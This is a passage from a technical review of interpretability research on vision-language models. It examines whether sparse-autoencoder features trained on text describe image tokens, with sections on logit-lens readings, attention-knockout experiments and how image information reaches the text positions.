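| 6 | the book title *The Blue Zones* (25) | magnification and inspection (32) | interior design (52) | weather conditions (24) |
| 10 | underwater animals and marine research (88) | physical structures or buildings (68) | cultural or traditional clothing (87) | aerial activities and operations (62) |
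| 12 | oceanic fauna and their habitats (77) | buildings and structures (87) | clothing and apparel (89) | divine creation and celestial glory (92) |

At layer 0, the dictionary's descriptions are mostly nonsense, and the same sports-teams feature is among the top two for boys, skyscrapers and clouds. By layer 10, the labels for dolphins and skyscrapers are sensible. However, a loose label can easily fit by luck. Even at layer 0, "real estate listings and office spaces" would probably pass as a match for a skyscraper.

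The result for dolphins at layer 10 is the most convincing, but the count of 88 covers only images that contain dolphins. CIFAR-100 also has whales, seals, otters, beavers, sharks, rays, trout, flatfish and aquarium fish, which together with dolphins make ten categories and 1,000 images. A feature could be active on all 1,000 and still pass the filter. Responding to the other nine categories would be correct for an "underwater animals" feature but incorrect for a "dolphin" feature, and the published counts don't show which of the two this is.

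The category "boy" raises a similar problem. Its top features concern clothing, and the second-ranked ones concern family relationships (83 images at layer 10) and parental guidance (60 images at layer 12). These labels aren't wrong, since the boys in the pictures presumably wear clothes, but they aren't specific to boys. The same features may well be active on CIFAR-100's separate categories for girls, men, women and babies.

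Clouds are the hardest case. At layer 12, the second most common feature, on 89 of the 100 images, has the label "terms related to cloud computing and infrastructure". A photograph of the sky has nothing to do with rented servers, so on the face of it this is a plain error. There are at least three ways it could have happened:

- The label may be too narrow. The feature may respond to the word "cloud" in any sense, while the text examples behind the label happened to be mostly about computing.
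- The feature may really be about computing in text, and the model may activate it on images because the word "cloud" connects the two. Fine-tuning on captions rewards the model for getting from a picture to a word, and the word is the same.
- The overlap may be accidental, like that of the "contract law" feature in the toy dictionary.

One result favours the explanation that the computing feature responds to the word "cloud". When Chen and colleagues used a dictionary trained on the instruction-tuned Gemma at the same layer, the most common feature for clouds was "the word 'cloud' in various contexts", on 80 images. Because that is a different dictionary, the result doesn't settle what the computing feature means. A simple text experiment could, by testing whether sentences about rain clouds and sentences about data centres both activate the feature. If both do, text and images share the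 feature, but it represents a word with two meanings. Its label would then mislead anyone using it to find out what a picture shows.

### What the classification scores show

Chen and colleagues also tested whether a linear classifier could predict an image's category from the dictionary features. They combined the features from all 576 image tokens into one list per image, either by adding up the activations or by keeping only the strongest ones from each token, and trained the classifier on these lists. They scored it with macro F1 (1 is perfect), which combines precision and recall for each category and averages the results across categories.

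They compared the classifier with these baselines:

| Baseline | Macro F1 |
|---|---|
| Linear classifier on the raw activation at the end-of-image token | 0.48 |
| ResNet, an older type of image classifier | 0.75 |
| The LLaVA model itself | 0.83 |
| The model's own vision encoder | 0.85 |

According to Chen and colleagues, the text-trained dictionary's features recovered nearly all of the vision encoder's performance. The features therefore preserve a lot of category information, but this result doesn't test whether their labels are accurate. The classifier never uses the labels, so the mislabelled cloud-computing feature could work as well as an accurately labelled one.

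The comparison with the low baseline of 0.48 overstates the dictionary's advantage, because the baseline classifier used a single position while the dictionary classifier used features from all 576 image tokens. Much of the gap may come from the extra positions rather than the dictionary. The baselines include neither a random dictionary nor a classifier on the raw activations from the same tokens, so it is unclear whether training on text contributed anything.

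The classifier's performance dropped when the researchers kept fewer than about ten features per token, so the category information is spread over many features rather than concentrated in one or two with accurate labels. The classifier did better when its input recorded only which features were active and not their strength. One possible reason is that the lengths of image tokens distort the strengths but leave the set of active features mostly intact. The best results came from layer 10, where the labels for dolphins also look best, and layer 17 did worse.

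The same group later repeated the classification test with Gemma Scope dictionaries and PaliGemma 2, and added photographs of flowers and Indian food. *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* also reports promising results, again using features from all tokens and ignoring how strongly they activated, but describes the image experiments as preliminary.

### Eyes and mouths in pictures made of text

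Some pictures consist entirely of text. ASCII art is made of typed characters, so two @ signs may be the eyes of a face. SVG is a code format that describes a picture as a list of shapes, each with its position, size and colour. In *Visual Features Across Modalities*, Tarng, Goel and Kauvar (2025) used dictionaries for a middle layer to study how Anthropic's models represent such pictures. They removed all comments and descriptions from the drawings so that no words indicated what a shape represented.

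Researchers found a feature in Claude Haiku 3.5 that was active on the eyes of an ASCII face, the circles for the eyes in an SVG face, and prose about eyes in several languages. In a version of the larger Claude Sonnet 4.5, they found features for mouths, noses, ears, legs and other body parts. Several of these were active on both an ASCII face and an SVG drawing of a dog.

This study tests near misses more than the others do. An @ sign activated the eye feature only when it followed enough characters to suggest a face, such as the top of a head. Likewise, a small circle in SVG activated the feature only when a larger circle came before it. When the researchers moved the eyes above the rest of the face, the feature stopped activating. In the code for a dog drawn by a person, the nose came before the eyes, and no nose feature was active until the researchers moved the nose after the eyes.

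The features also activated on the wrong parts of the drawing. The eye feature was partly active on the dog's ears and nose. When the researchers moved the curves of the mouth away from the eyes in the code, the mouth feature became most active on the dog's red collar and stayed active through the bell. The collar is a red rounded rectangle, which looks rather like a mouth, so this may be a reasonable guess from limited context. But someone who saw only the feature's label would think that the code there drew a mouth.

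Tarng and colleagues also tested how features affect output by giving the model the code for a smiling face and asking for a similar drawing. Subtracting a "say smile" feature, which they had found using ordinary sentences, turned the smile into a frown, or into a straight mouth at intermediate strength. The same feature turned an ASCII smile into a frown. Adding a "say cat" feature gave the face ears, whiskers and a muzzle. At least in these examples, a feature found in prose can control a drawing.

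Steering worked best with what Tarng and colleagues call "motor" features, which make the model more likely to produce a concept. Features that are active when the concept appears in the input were less effective. This complicates the requirement that a shared feature have the same effect in both modalities. A feature that detects smiles may fail to make the model produce one and still be essential for answering a question about a smile, so removing a detector is a better test than adding it.

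Anthropic asks readers to treat the work as preliminary, like results a colleague shares at a lab meeting. A more basic reason not to apply it directly to photographs is that ASCII and SVG enter the language model as ordinary text tokens, without a vision encoder or a projector, and their vectors have the usual lengths for text. Both formats are common in web text, so a dictionary trained on it has probably had examples of them. Results on SVG files don't show whether the projector's output for a photograph lies near the directions the dictionary has learned, which remains an open question.

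The dependence on order may not apply to photographs either. The language model processes SVG code from beginning to end, so a shape that comes early has no context. With a photograph, the vision encoder can give even the first patch context from the rest of the picture. The drawings do show that a model can represent "eye" as something more general than the word, which makes shared features for photographs more plausible.

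### Overlap between definitions and descriptions in LLaVA 1.5

Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, tested for features shared between text and images in LLaVA 1.5. They trained their dictionary on activations from a middle layer while LLaVA captioned ImageNet images, not on text, so it could learn features for how LLaVA processes images. Any overlap they found is evidence about LLaVA's activations, and only indirectly about whether an existing text-trained dictionary would work.

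LLaVA was given two prompts for each concept. The first was a request to define the concept, such as "What is a clock?", with no image. The second was a picture, such as one of a clock, with a request to describe it that didn't name the object. For nearly all the concepts examined, many of the same features were in the top 1% for both prompts.

Two random lists would share only about 1% of their members, so chance alone is unlikely to explain a large overlap. But Olson and colleagues took the image features from LLaVA's response, not from the image tokens. By that point, the model is writing about a clock in both cases and may well use the word. The overlap could simply mean that two passages about clocks activate the same features, which would be expected.

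Olson and colleagues describe the result as a qualitative observation that needs further validation. Reading the features at the image-token positions, before LLaVA has written anything, would rule out the possibility that they are responding to words in its answer. The comparison also needs mismatched pairs, such as the definition of a clock and the description of a whale, because some features may be active whenever LLaVA answers any question.

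## How well text-trained dictionaries fit image-token positions

Reading features at the image-token positions, before the model has written anything, avoids the problem with the clock experiment. Venhoff and colleagues did this at every layer of their vision-language model, in which a linear projector connects a frozen CLIP encoder to a frozen Gemma-2-2b-it. The text-trained Gemma Scope dictionaries fitted image tokens poorly in the early layers, but from around layer 18 of 26 they fitted them about as well as they fitted text. In 2026, Kravets and colleagues found the same late improvement in two Gemma models but no improvement at any depth in a Llama model.

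### Error and density at each layer

Venhoff and colleagues took 5,000 examples from the data used to fine-tune LLaVA-1.5, each with an image, an instruction and an answer. At every layer $l$, they passed the image tokens through the dictionary for that layer and computed two averages:

$$E_l = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert x_i^l-\hat{x}_i^l\rVert_2^2, \qquad S_l = \frac{1}{M}\cdot\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert f_l(x_i^l)\rVert_0$$

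$x_i^l$ is the residual stream at image token $i$, $\hat{x}_i^l$ is its reconstruction, $N$ is the number of image tokens and $M$ is the number of features. $E_l$ is the average squared error. $\lVert\cdot\rVert_0$ counts nonzero features, so $S_l$ is the density. Venhoff and colleagues call it sparsity, although a higher value means a less sparse description. In a dictionary of 16,384 features, a density of 0.005 means about 82 active features per position.

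They computed the same numbers at the text positions that follow the image and for their text-only prompts, which state the answer before the question. A text-only prompt contains much less for the dictionary to describe than 256 vectors from a photograph. The results on these prompts are a good guide to how the dictionary normally behaves on text at that layer, but not to how it would handle a text description as detailed as the photograph.

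At image tokens, reconstruction error and density both start high and fall to the levels seen for text near layer 18. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that image content is by then "fully mapped" onto the language model's features, and that the vision encoder's output is fundamentally misaligned with the language model's early layers.

The two measures don't support "fully", because both also depend on the length of the activations. If text activations grow longer with depth while image activations stay the same length, the two errors will approach each other even if the dictionary keeps losing the same share of each. Longer text activations can't be the whole explanation, though, because the error at the image tokens falls, which means the image activations must either become shorter or fit better. Reporting the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) at each layer would help separate these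 possibilities.

### The matching rate

Low error and density would not show that the active features have anything to do with the picture. Venhoff and colleagues tested this separately on 1,000 examples, using the matching rate. For each layer, they:

1. ran the dictionary on all the image tokens of a picture;
2. discarded any feature that was active on more than 5% of the images, or on more than 0.5% of the text from which its label came;
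3. took the three remaining features with the strongest activation anywhere in the picture;
4. asked GPT-4o whether any of the three labels strongly matched a concept in the image;
5. counted the share of pictures for which the answer was yes.

They also applied this procedure to the text-only prompts. They left out the text positions that follow an image, because features there can come from the question's words. The matching rate rises steeply in the middle-to-late layers and levels off near layer 18, as the other two measures do. This is the best evidence that the change at that depth involves meaning, not only the size of the vectors.

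The test is easy to pass, however. One suitable label out of three is enough, and it can come from any of the 256 patches. A picture of a dog passes even if one patch activates a "dog" feature and the rest activate nonsense. A picture with ten objects also needs only one match, so the matching rate does not measure how much of the picture the dictionary describes.

Some labels will match by luck. If each label has a probability $p$ of fitting a random picture, and the three are independent, the chance that at least one fits is

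$$c = 1-(1-p)^3$$

The chance level is 27% with $p = 0.1$ and 49% with $p = 0.2$. The text-only prompts don't measure it, because they contain the right answer and so give a rate closer to an upper limit. Shuffling the pictures before the judge compares them with the labels would give the chance level, $c$. If the matching rate without shuffling is $r$, then $(r-c)/(1-c)$ estimates the share of pictures with a genuine match. For example, a matching rate of 60% and a chance level of 27% would give an estimate of about 45%.

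The matching rate may rise with depth because the chance level rises too. Features in early layers often respond to particular words or fragments of words, so their labels may fit few pictures. Labels in later layers may be broader and fit more pictures by chance. The shuffled test is therefore necessary at every layer.

The frequency filter would remove even an accurate "people" feature, because people appear in far more than 5% of everyday photographs. It may also affect early layers more than others, because image tokens there activate many features at once, so more features will exceed the 5% limit. The filter may then discard correct features along with the noise, which could explain part of the low matching rate in these layers.

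### The improvement is absent in Llama

Kravets and colleagues repeated the measurements with three frozen language models and three frozen vision encoders: CLIP; DINOv2, which learned from images without captions; and I-JEPA, which learned by predicting parts of images. They trained a linear projector for each of the nine combinations. They mainly studied projectors trained to fit the dictionary, but also trained ordinary ones for comparison. The dictionaries came from Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite judged the labels on 1,000 examples.

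These are the results for the ordinary projectors with DINOv2, along with the models' accuracy on two tests of questions about pictures:

| Language model | Error and density at image tokens | Matching rate | GQA | POPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B-it | high until near the end | rises in later layers | 43.5% | 76.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | high until near the end | rises in later layers | 47.4% | 83.8% |
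| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | high at every layer | low at every layer | 41.0% | 76.6% |

The late improvement in Gemma therefore doesn't depend on CLIP or on model size, though it comes somewhat later here than layer 18. Even in Gemma, the matching rate is not high. For Gemma-2-2B-it with DINOv2, Kravets and colleagues report that training the projector to fit the dictionary roughly tripled the average rate across layers, to 63%. This suggests an average of around 20% with the ordinary projector, without correcting for chance matches.

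Kravets and colleagues attribute Llama's result to its internal space, which they say is harder for a projector to target without guidance. Llama's GQA accuracy rose to 51.6% when they trained the projector to fit the dictionary, which gives their view some support because it shows that the ordinary projector was not the best possible. But even with the ordinary projector, the Llama model answers questions about pictures nearly as well as the smaller Gemma model, although Llama's dictionary doesn't fit the image tokens at any depth. The ordinary projector must therefore be producing vectors that Llama can use, so a poor dictionary fit doesn't prevent a model from using an image.

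Llama Scope's dictionaries are of the TopK type, which caps the number of active features. Image tokens in Llama can therefore activate more features than text only if Kravets and colleagues ran the dictionaries with thresholds instead. If they did, the length of the vectors may contribute to the high density.

The same caution applies to a causal test. Kravets and colleagues also tried their object removal on the ordinary models, using 100 photographs and changing the first two or three layers. With DINOv2, Gemma-2-2B-it still mentioned the object in 88 cases, Gemma-2-9B-it in 89 and Llama in all 100. These models may not use the text direction for an object at those patches. However, the subtraction always had a strength of 10, which would have almost no effect on an image token with a length in the thousands, even if the direction were right.

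### Is the image content too detailed for text features?

There are three main explanations for the poor fit. Image tokens may lie outside the range of activations that text produces, for example because their activation vectors are much longer. They may contain visual detail for which a text-trained dictionary has no feature. Or their content may be describable in terms of text, but the dictionary is bad at detecting it. All three can be true at once, and the first may cause the third.

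The missing-detail explanation is plausible because text rarely specifies things like the exact texture of a wall. But sparse dictionaries can describe image content. Rajaram and colleagues replaced LLaVA-NeXT's activations with reconstructions from their joint dictionaries and measured how much of the model's ability to predict the next word survived, compared with setting the activations to zero. The results were fairly close to those for dictionaries of text-only models.

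Vision encoders provide similar evidence from before the projector. *Beyond Semantics: Disentangling Information Scope in Sparse Autoencoders for CLIP* (2026), which is not the 2025 paper with the same main title, reports on dictionaries trained directly on the encoders' activations. For CLIP ViT-L/14, the dictionary used about 29 features per token and had an FVU of 0.18. On tokens with unusually long activation vectors, it used about 14 features and had an FVU of 0.04. A dictionary can therefore describe long vectors well if its training data includes them.

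Neither result shows how many of the features needed to represent images are already in a text-trained dictionary. A direct test would remove the average difference between image and text tokens, then check whether the remaining reconstruction error contains information about what is in the picture. If a classifier can identify a wall's texture from the error but not from the reconstruction, the dictionary lacks features for texture.

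### Reading image tokens as words

Researchers can also read image tokens without a dictionary. The most common method is the logit lens, which multiplies the vector $h$ at some position and layer by $W_U$, the matrix that normally turns the final layer's output into a score for every word in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring words serve as a reading of $h$.

Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024) applied this to LLaVA 1.5 in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*. They used 170 COCO photographs with fairly large objects and checked whether the top word at each patch of the object was its category name. In the best layer for each photograph, the top word was correct at an average of 23.7% of these patches, and the best layer averaged 25.7 of 33. In Qwen2-VL-2B, the figure was 6.5%, and the best layer averaged 25.1 of 29.

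Choosing the best layer separately for each photograph inflates the percentages, while requiring the exact category makes them look worse because many readings are more specific than the category. Some patches of a patterned sweater, for instance, gave the beginning of "diamond". A picture of a switch gave the words for "year" and "month" in Chinese and Korean.

These results seem to confirm that image tokens become readable only in the middle-to-late layers, and *Encoded but Unused* (2026) reports a similar pattern, with the depth varying by object. But Venhoff and colleagues point out that the logit lens is not a fair test of early layers. It translates activations into output words, and activations take a form suited to this only towards the end of the model. A blank or meaningless result at layer 3 may mean that the image token has no readable content, or only that the lens can't yet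 translate it.

Another problem with the method is that developers usually train these models to predict the words of a caption or an answer, not anything at image positions, so the predictions there are vague. *MMNeuron* (2024) reports that at every layer they are generally more spread out across the vocabulary than predictions at text positions. When they are sharp, they may concern what comes next. For example, in a picture that contains the written word "couch", one model's image token gave "potato".

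### Reading image tokens through similar text

Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *LatentLens*, interpreted image tokens using words in context instead of the output vocabulary. They ran about 3 million short descriptions, such as "stone tower with gold clocks", through a language model and stored the words' activations at eight layers. They then described each image token by the five words whose stored activations, from any of those layers, had the highest cosine similarity to it.

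The test covered nine combinations of a frozen language model and a frozen vision encoder, each connected by a small trained network. GPT-5 looked at the picture with the patch outlined and counted the image token as readable if at least one of the five words was related to the patch or to something elsewhere in the picture. Its judgments agreed with those of human annotators on 84% of 1,020 examples. For almost all the combinations, 60 to 85% of image tokens were readable at every layer, including the input. With the logit lens, fewer than 25% were readable in the early layers.

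For four of the combinations, Krojer and colleagues also tried the tuned lens, which adds a trained correction for each layer before using the output vocabulary. These are the average percentages of readable tokens across layers:

| Method | LLaMA3-8B with DINOv2 | LLaMA3-8B with SigLIP | Qwen2-7B with SigLIP | OLMo-7B with CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest text | 77.4 | 62.3 | 74.3 | 72.3 |
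| Logit lens | 7.2 | 7.1 | 10.8 | 34.3 |
| Tuned lens | 6.4 | 8.9 | 7.4 | 25.2 |

The Llama results are especially relevant because the model tested, Llama 3, is closely related to the Llama 3.1 Instruct model that Kravets and colleagues used, and both use encoders from the DINOv2 family. Most of Llama 3's image tokens become readable when they are compared with text in context, although the logit lens finds almost nothing in them.

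The percentages overstate how readable the image tokens are. A projector trained on only 800 examples scored about 12%, which Krojer and colleagues call near-random. More worryingly, when a projector was trained only to indicate whether an object was at the top or bottom of the picture, about 38% of its image tokens still passed, because of a few generic words such as "upper", "background" and "outside". The judge also accepted words for things elsewhere in the picture, so a readable token need not describe its own patch. But 38% is well below the 72% that the same pair of models reached after training on captions. A purely linear projector also reached almost exactly 72%, so Venhoff and colleagues' use of a linear projector is unlikely to explain the poor fit.

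Krojer and colleagues did not test whether the model uses the information these readings describe. A token's similarity to the word "clocks" is evidence that the token contains information about something like clocks, but the model may not use that information in its answer.

### Pictures built from the first layer

Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026), in *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, started instead with a word and produced a picture. They took the activation of a word such as "Jupiter" at some layer of Gemma 3 4B and subtracted the average activation of 100 other words to isolate what was specific to it. They then adjusted the pixels of a plain grey image until its image tokens, minus the average token of the original grey image, pointed in the same direction as the word's remaining activation. If GPT-5 could recognise the picture as Jupiter, the text and image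 directions must have had something in common.

The experiment covered over 100 concepts at seven layers. Even at layer 1, GPT-5 recognised more than half of the animals, about 70% of the seasons and about half of the activities. It usually needed a hint such as "What animal is in the image", and without one it reliably recognised only the animals. Some of the pictures contained the written word for the concept, which is still a link between image and text, but a less interesting one than a recognisable animal. There is no count of these pictures.

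When the search for a picture produces nothing recognisable, the search itself may only have failed, so this method gives a lower limit on what image and text share. A simpler experiment with real photographs avoids this problem. Wybitul and colleagues compared the words "apple" and "orange" with 100 photographs of each fruit. In roughly the first 15 of the model's 34 layers, and again from about layer 22, each word was more similar to its own fruit than to the other. In between, both words were more similar to random noise than to either fruit. This didn't happen in a second model, InternVL 3 8B.

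Wybitul and colleagues present their results as a challenge to both Venhoff and Neo, but they used Gemma 3, whose language model learned from images during training. That training may have brought the early layers closer together. Venhoff and colleagues kept their language model frozen. Krojer and colleagues also used frozen language models, so their results are the better comparison.

### Legible tokens can still fit badly

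Together, these readings contradict the claim that image tokens are unrelated to text in the early layers. They are still consistent with the poor fit measured for text-trained dictionaries in those layers, because an image token's vector can point slightly towards the right text and mostly in other directions.

Krojer and colleagues report that at layer 16, in several of their models, the cosine similarity between an image token and its nearest text vector clustered around two values, one between 0.15 and 0.2 and the other between 0.35 and 0.4. If the nearest text vector were the only feature available, the reconstruction would miss 84% of the token's squared length at a cosine of 0.4 and 98% at 0.15. A dictionary can combine dozens of features and should do better, but its error could still be large. The two clusters also suggest that some image tokens, perhaps those from plain backgrounds,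 lie much further from text than others. If so, an average over all tokens hides this difference.

Length probably explains part of the rest. Krojer and colleagues found that image tokens were longer than text tokens in all nine models, often 10 to 100 times as long. In LLaMA3-8B and Qwen2-7B, some had lengths above 100,000. Length doesn't affect their nearest-text method, because cosine similarity depends only on direction, but it does affect which of a dictionary's features pass their thresholds.

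A token with a very long vector also changes direction slowly. Suppose an image token has a length of 10,000 and each of 32 layers adds a vector of length 10. Even if all the additions point in the same direction, at right angles to the token, they turn it by less than 2 degrees. The first addition alone would turn a text token of length 1 by about 84 degrees. Consistent with this, the measured cosine between text tokens and their own starting vectors often fell below 0.4 by layer 4, while for image tokens it often stayed above 0.8 through the middle layers. This could explain why the fit never improves in Llama, since image tokens that barely turn cannot come to resemble text tokens in later layers. It remains a guess without the lengths of the image tokens in Kravets and colleagues' models.

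Image tokens may also resemble text from a different layer. Krojer and colleagues found that image tokens at the input were usually closest to text activations from the middle of the model, around layers 8 to 16, rather than to text at the input. They attribute this to the vision encoder, which has already combined information from across the picture. A dictionary trained on layer 1 text has learned features for words that carry little information about their context, so it fits these image tokens poorly. In some models, including the one combining OLMo-7B and SigLIP, image tokens were closest to text from their own layer only from about layer 8 onwards. In the LLaMA3 models, they stayed closest to text from one fixed layer throughout, which is consistent with the dictionaries for most layers never fitting.

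Another problem is that image and text activations have different averages. In three finished models, Qwen2-VL-7B, Qwen2.5-VL-32B and LLaVA-NeXT-34B, the nearest-text method did badly at some layers. A few text activations were the nearest neighbours of most image tokens, whatever the picture showed, much as some dictionary features are active on every image. Krojer and colleagues corrected this in November 2026 by rescaling each dimension of the image and text activations with its own average and spread. At every layer, between about 50% and 80% of the tokens were then readable.

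The same correction could be tried on a dictionary. For each dimension, a researcher would convert the image token $x$ into the range of text:

$$x' = \mu_{\text{text}} + \sigma_{\text{text}}\,\frac{x-\mu_{\text{image}}}{\sigma_{\text{image}}}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the average and spread of that dimension in each modality. If this change raises the matching rate in the early layers well above its shuffled level, the main problem was the range of the activations rather than a lack of suitable features. Running the dictionaries for layers 8 to 16 on the image tokens of layer 1 would similarly test the mismatch in depth. Both experiments need only existing dictionaries and labels. Llama is the best place to start because its image tokens can be read with one method, yet its dictionaries do not fit them at any layer.

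## Where in the model image content is used

A text-trained dictionary that accurately describes the image tokens at layer 20 helps explain the model's answer only if the model still uses those tokens after that layer. If the model has already copied the relevant image information to the text positions by layer 12, the image-token features at layer 20 may describe information that no longer affects the answer.

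### How attention moves image content

The model predicts each word from the residual stream at the last position, so image content has to get there first. Attention is the only part of the model that moves information between positions. In simplified form, one attention head at layer $l$ adds this vector to position $t$:

$$a_t^{l} = \sum_{i\le t}\alpha_{ti}^{l}\,W^{l}\,h_i^{l-1}, \qquad \sum_{i\le t}\alpha_{ti}^{l}=1$$

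Here $h_i^{l-1}$ is the residual stream at position $i$ after the previous layer, $W^l$ is a trained matrix that determines what the head copies, and $\alpha_{ti}^l$ is the share of position $t$'s attention that goes to position $i$. A text position that gives a large share of its attention to an image token receives part of that token's content.

Image content can reach the last position directly, when that position attends to the image tokens, or indirectly, when the words of the question attend to the image tokens in one layer and the last position attends to those words in a later one. For example, if the image shows a cat and the question is "What animal is on the sofa?", the position of "animal" might pick up information about the cat and pass it to the last position.

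An image token's activation at layer $l$ can affect the answer only through attention in later layers. There is no attention after the final layer, so even a perfect description of the image tokens there would not help explain the answer. Experiments are needed to find how much earlier the image tokens stop affecting the answer.

### Probing, steering and zeroing in LLaVA-NeXT

Rajaram and colleagues ran three such experiments on LLaVA-NeXT 7B, which connects a CLIP encoder to the 32-layer language model Vicuna 7B through a two-layer projector. The developers fine-tuned the language model on images.

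In the first, linear classifiers could predict a picture's ImageNet category from the average of its image tokens throughout the model, about as well as classifiers trained on the outputs of some dedicated image models. Averaging discards where things were in the picture, so the result concerns the main category and not the finer details.

In the second experiment, they tested whether the model uses this information by adding the difference between two categories' average image activations, for 50 random pairs of categories. When they steered a picture of a chicken towards "pizza", the description changed to a roast chicken and, at a higher strength, to a pizza. When they steered a picture of two lions towards "backpack", the description changed to two people in lion costumes, then to two people wearing backpacks.

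Steering worked best in the early and middle layers. Rajaram and colleagues suspected that the model no longer used the image tokens in later layers, so in the third experiment they set them all to zero at a chosen layer. In early layers this ruined the model's descriptions, but after layer 12 it had almost no effect on their coherence. They concluded that image information moves to the text positions in the early to middle layers.

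Coherence is a weak test of this conclusion. The judge model rated whether the text was well formed, and the human graders who checked its ratings chose the more grammatical of two answers. Given a picture of a cat on a sofa, the model being tested could have lost information about the sofa's colour, or even about the cat, and still scored well.

The damage in early layers is also ambiguous, because zeros at hundreds of positions are unlike anything in the model's training and may disrupt its language whether or not it relies on the image. The steering results are better evidence because they depend on what the model describes.

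### Why directions from text failed

Rajaram and colleagues also tried to steer the image tokens with directions built from category names. These directions came from either the unembedding matrix, which the logit lens uses, or the model's activations on the names at the same layer. Neither kind did better than random vectors, whereas the image-derived directions did far better.

They consider this unsurprising, because text features are more present in later layers, where the model no longer uses the image tokens to write captions. The directions may also have come from the wrong depth. Krojer and colleagues found that image tokens in early layers most resemble text activations from about layers 8 to 16. Adding a text direction from layer 12 to image tokens at layer 4 might therefore work better than adding one from layer 4. Unembedding vectors fit the model's output, which is even further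 from the early layers.

There is also evidence that text-derived directions can help with images. *Textual Steering Vectors Can Improve Visual Understanding in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Gan, Fu and colleagues, 2025) derives steering vectors from the text-only language models inside several vision-language models, using sparse autoencoders, differences between average activations, and linear probes. Steering with these vectors consistently improved accuracy on visual tasks. Differences between average activations worked especially well, raising accuracy by up to 7.3% on spatial relations and up to 3.3% on counting.

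The two results are compatible because the tasks are very different. A direction for spatial relations may help a model use information it already has about the picture, whereas Rajaram and colleagues needed a direction that would replace one object with another. Two simple kinds of object direction failed in one model, which does not show that text features fail in general.

### Tracing the route by blocking attention

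Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, used attention knockout to find out when image content moves. They prevented one group of positions from attending to another in a block of nine layers by setting the relevant attention scores to minus infinity, which makes those attention shares zero and increases the others to compensate. They then measured how much the probability of the correct answer fell.

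Their main results are for LLaVA-1.5-13B, which has 40 layers, on six types of question that it usually answers correctly:

| Blocked route | Where blocking mattered | Relative fall in probability |
|---|---|---|
| Image to question | layers 0 to 4, then around layer 10 | about 60%, then about 21% for four of the six types |
| Question to last position | middle layers | up to about 30% for questions about attributes |
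| Image to last position | almost nowhere | slight, and mainly for questions about where an object is |

Zhang and colleagues also blocked parts of the picture separately. Blocking patches outside the objects in the question accounted for most of the first fall, and blocking patches containing those objects accounted for most of the second. They conclude that the question's positions first receive general information about the whole picture, then details relevant to the question. The pattern was similar in three other models, including a 7B LLaVA-NeXT model based on Vicuna.

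Removing the image tokens from the last 20 of 40 layers in a larger LLaVA-NeXT model left accuracy on the six question types unchanged and reduced answer time by about 40%. This is better evidence for early transfer than a coherence score, because a fluent but wrong answer counts as an error. However, the answers were only a word or short phrase, so the text positions needed to hold just enough of the picture to answer one question.

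*What's in the Image?* (2024) reports that a model asked for a full description could still describe part of a picture when the words it generated could not attend to the image tokens. It relied only on what the prompt's positions had already received from the image, and its descriptions scored 0.4 on F1, where 1 is perfect. When the prompt's positions could not attend to the image, the model failed completely. Blocking the answer's access to the image therefore doesn't remove image information from the model, so *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* (2026) controls access from the question and from the answer separately.

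In other experiments, the most important layers came somewhat later. Palacios, Basile and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction*, made image tokens skip a range of layers by copying them past unchanged, and stopped text positions from attending to them in those layers. Skipping the first six layers preserved over 90% of the models' performance gain from having the image. Skipping five layers at a time reduced performance most around layer 8 in LLaVA-1.5-7B, layer 12 in InternVL2-8B and layer 16 in LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-4B.

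This seems to conflict with the large effect that Zhang and colleagues found in layers 0 to 4. Part of the reason may be that they measured probability, which can fall by 60% without changing the answer. They also found a smaller early effect in the 7B version of LLaVA-1.5 than in the 13B. *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) also finds that image information is transferred later, mainly through a few attention heads in the middle-to-late layers.

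### When the object's identity arrives too late

Even when image content reaches the text positions, the layer at which it becomes available can affect what the model does with it. *Too Late to Recall* (Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues, 2025) examines two-step questions, such as naming the country of a glacier in a photograph. The model has to identify the glacier, then recall which country it is in. In the language models tested, early layers do much of the fact recall, so if the glacier's identity becomes available only in later layers, it may be too late for the early layers to use.

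One study compared 14 vision-language models, which were shown an image of a subject, with text-only versions, which were given the subject's name. It used only questions where the vision-language model had identified the subject correctly. Accuracy was lower with the image for 11 of the 14 models. LLaVA-MORE scored 41% with the name and 23% with the image, while Gemma-3-12B scored 40% with either.

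Venhoff and colleagues trained classifiers on the average activation at the question's positions to find the layers where the pictured object's identity is available there. In three LLaVA-type models, the classifiers identified the object reliably only from the middle-to-late layers. In Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the classifiers did well at every layer. Rajaram and colleagues could decode the category from LLaVA-NeXT's image tokens throughout the model, so information can be present at the image tokens well before it is available at the question's positions.

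A causal test supports this explanation. Venhoff and colleagues inserted early-layer outputs from the text-only models, which had received the name, into the LLaVA-type models. On questions that only the text-only model had answered correctly, this recovered 35% of the accuracy gap, compared with 16% when they inserted the outputs at random positions. Much of the gap remained, so late identification is probably not the only problem.

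### Newer models use image tokens later

Most of the evidence for early transfer comes from removing something and checking whether the model still works. Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, point out that this shows what a model can do without a route, and not which route it normally uses. They instead took pairs of pictures with the same question but different answers. While the model processed the first picture, they replaced its image-token activations at one layer with those from the second. The score for each replacement was

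$$R=\frac{P_{\text{swap}}(y_2)-P_1(y_2)}{P_2(y_2)-P_1(y_2)}$$

where $y_2$ is the correct answer for the second picture, $P_1$ and $P_2$ are the model's normal probabilities with each picture, and $P_{\text{swap}}$ is the probability after the swap. A score of 1 means that the swap changed the answer completely. They also did the same with the activations at the question's positions.

When Qwen3-VL-4B was asked an open question about what an object was, swapping the image tokens changed its answer even deep in the model, while swapping the question's positions had no effect at any layer. When it was asked how two objects were arranged, the image tokens affected the answer only until the middle layers, after which the question's positions determined it. Listing the possible answers in the prompt made the question's positions matter for object recognition too.

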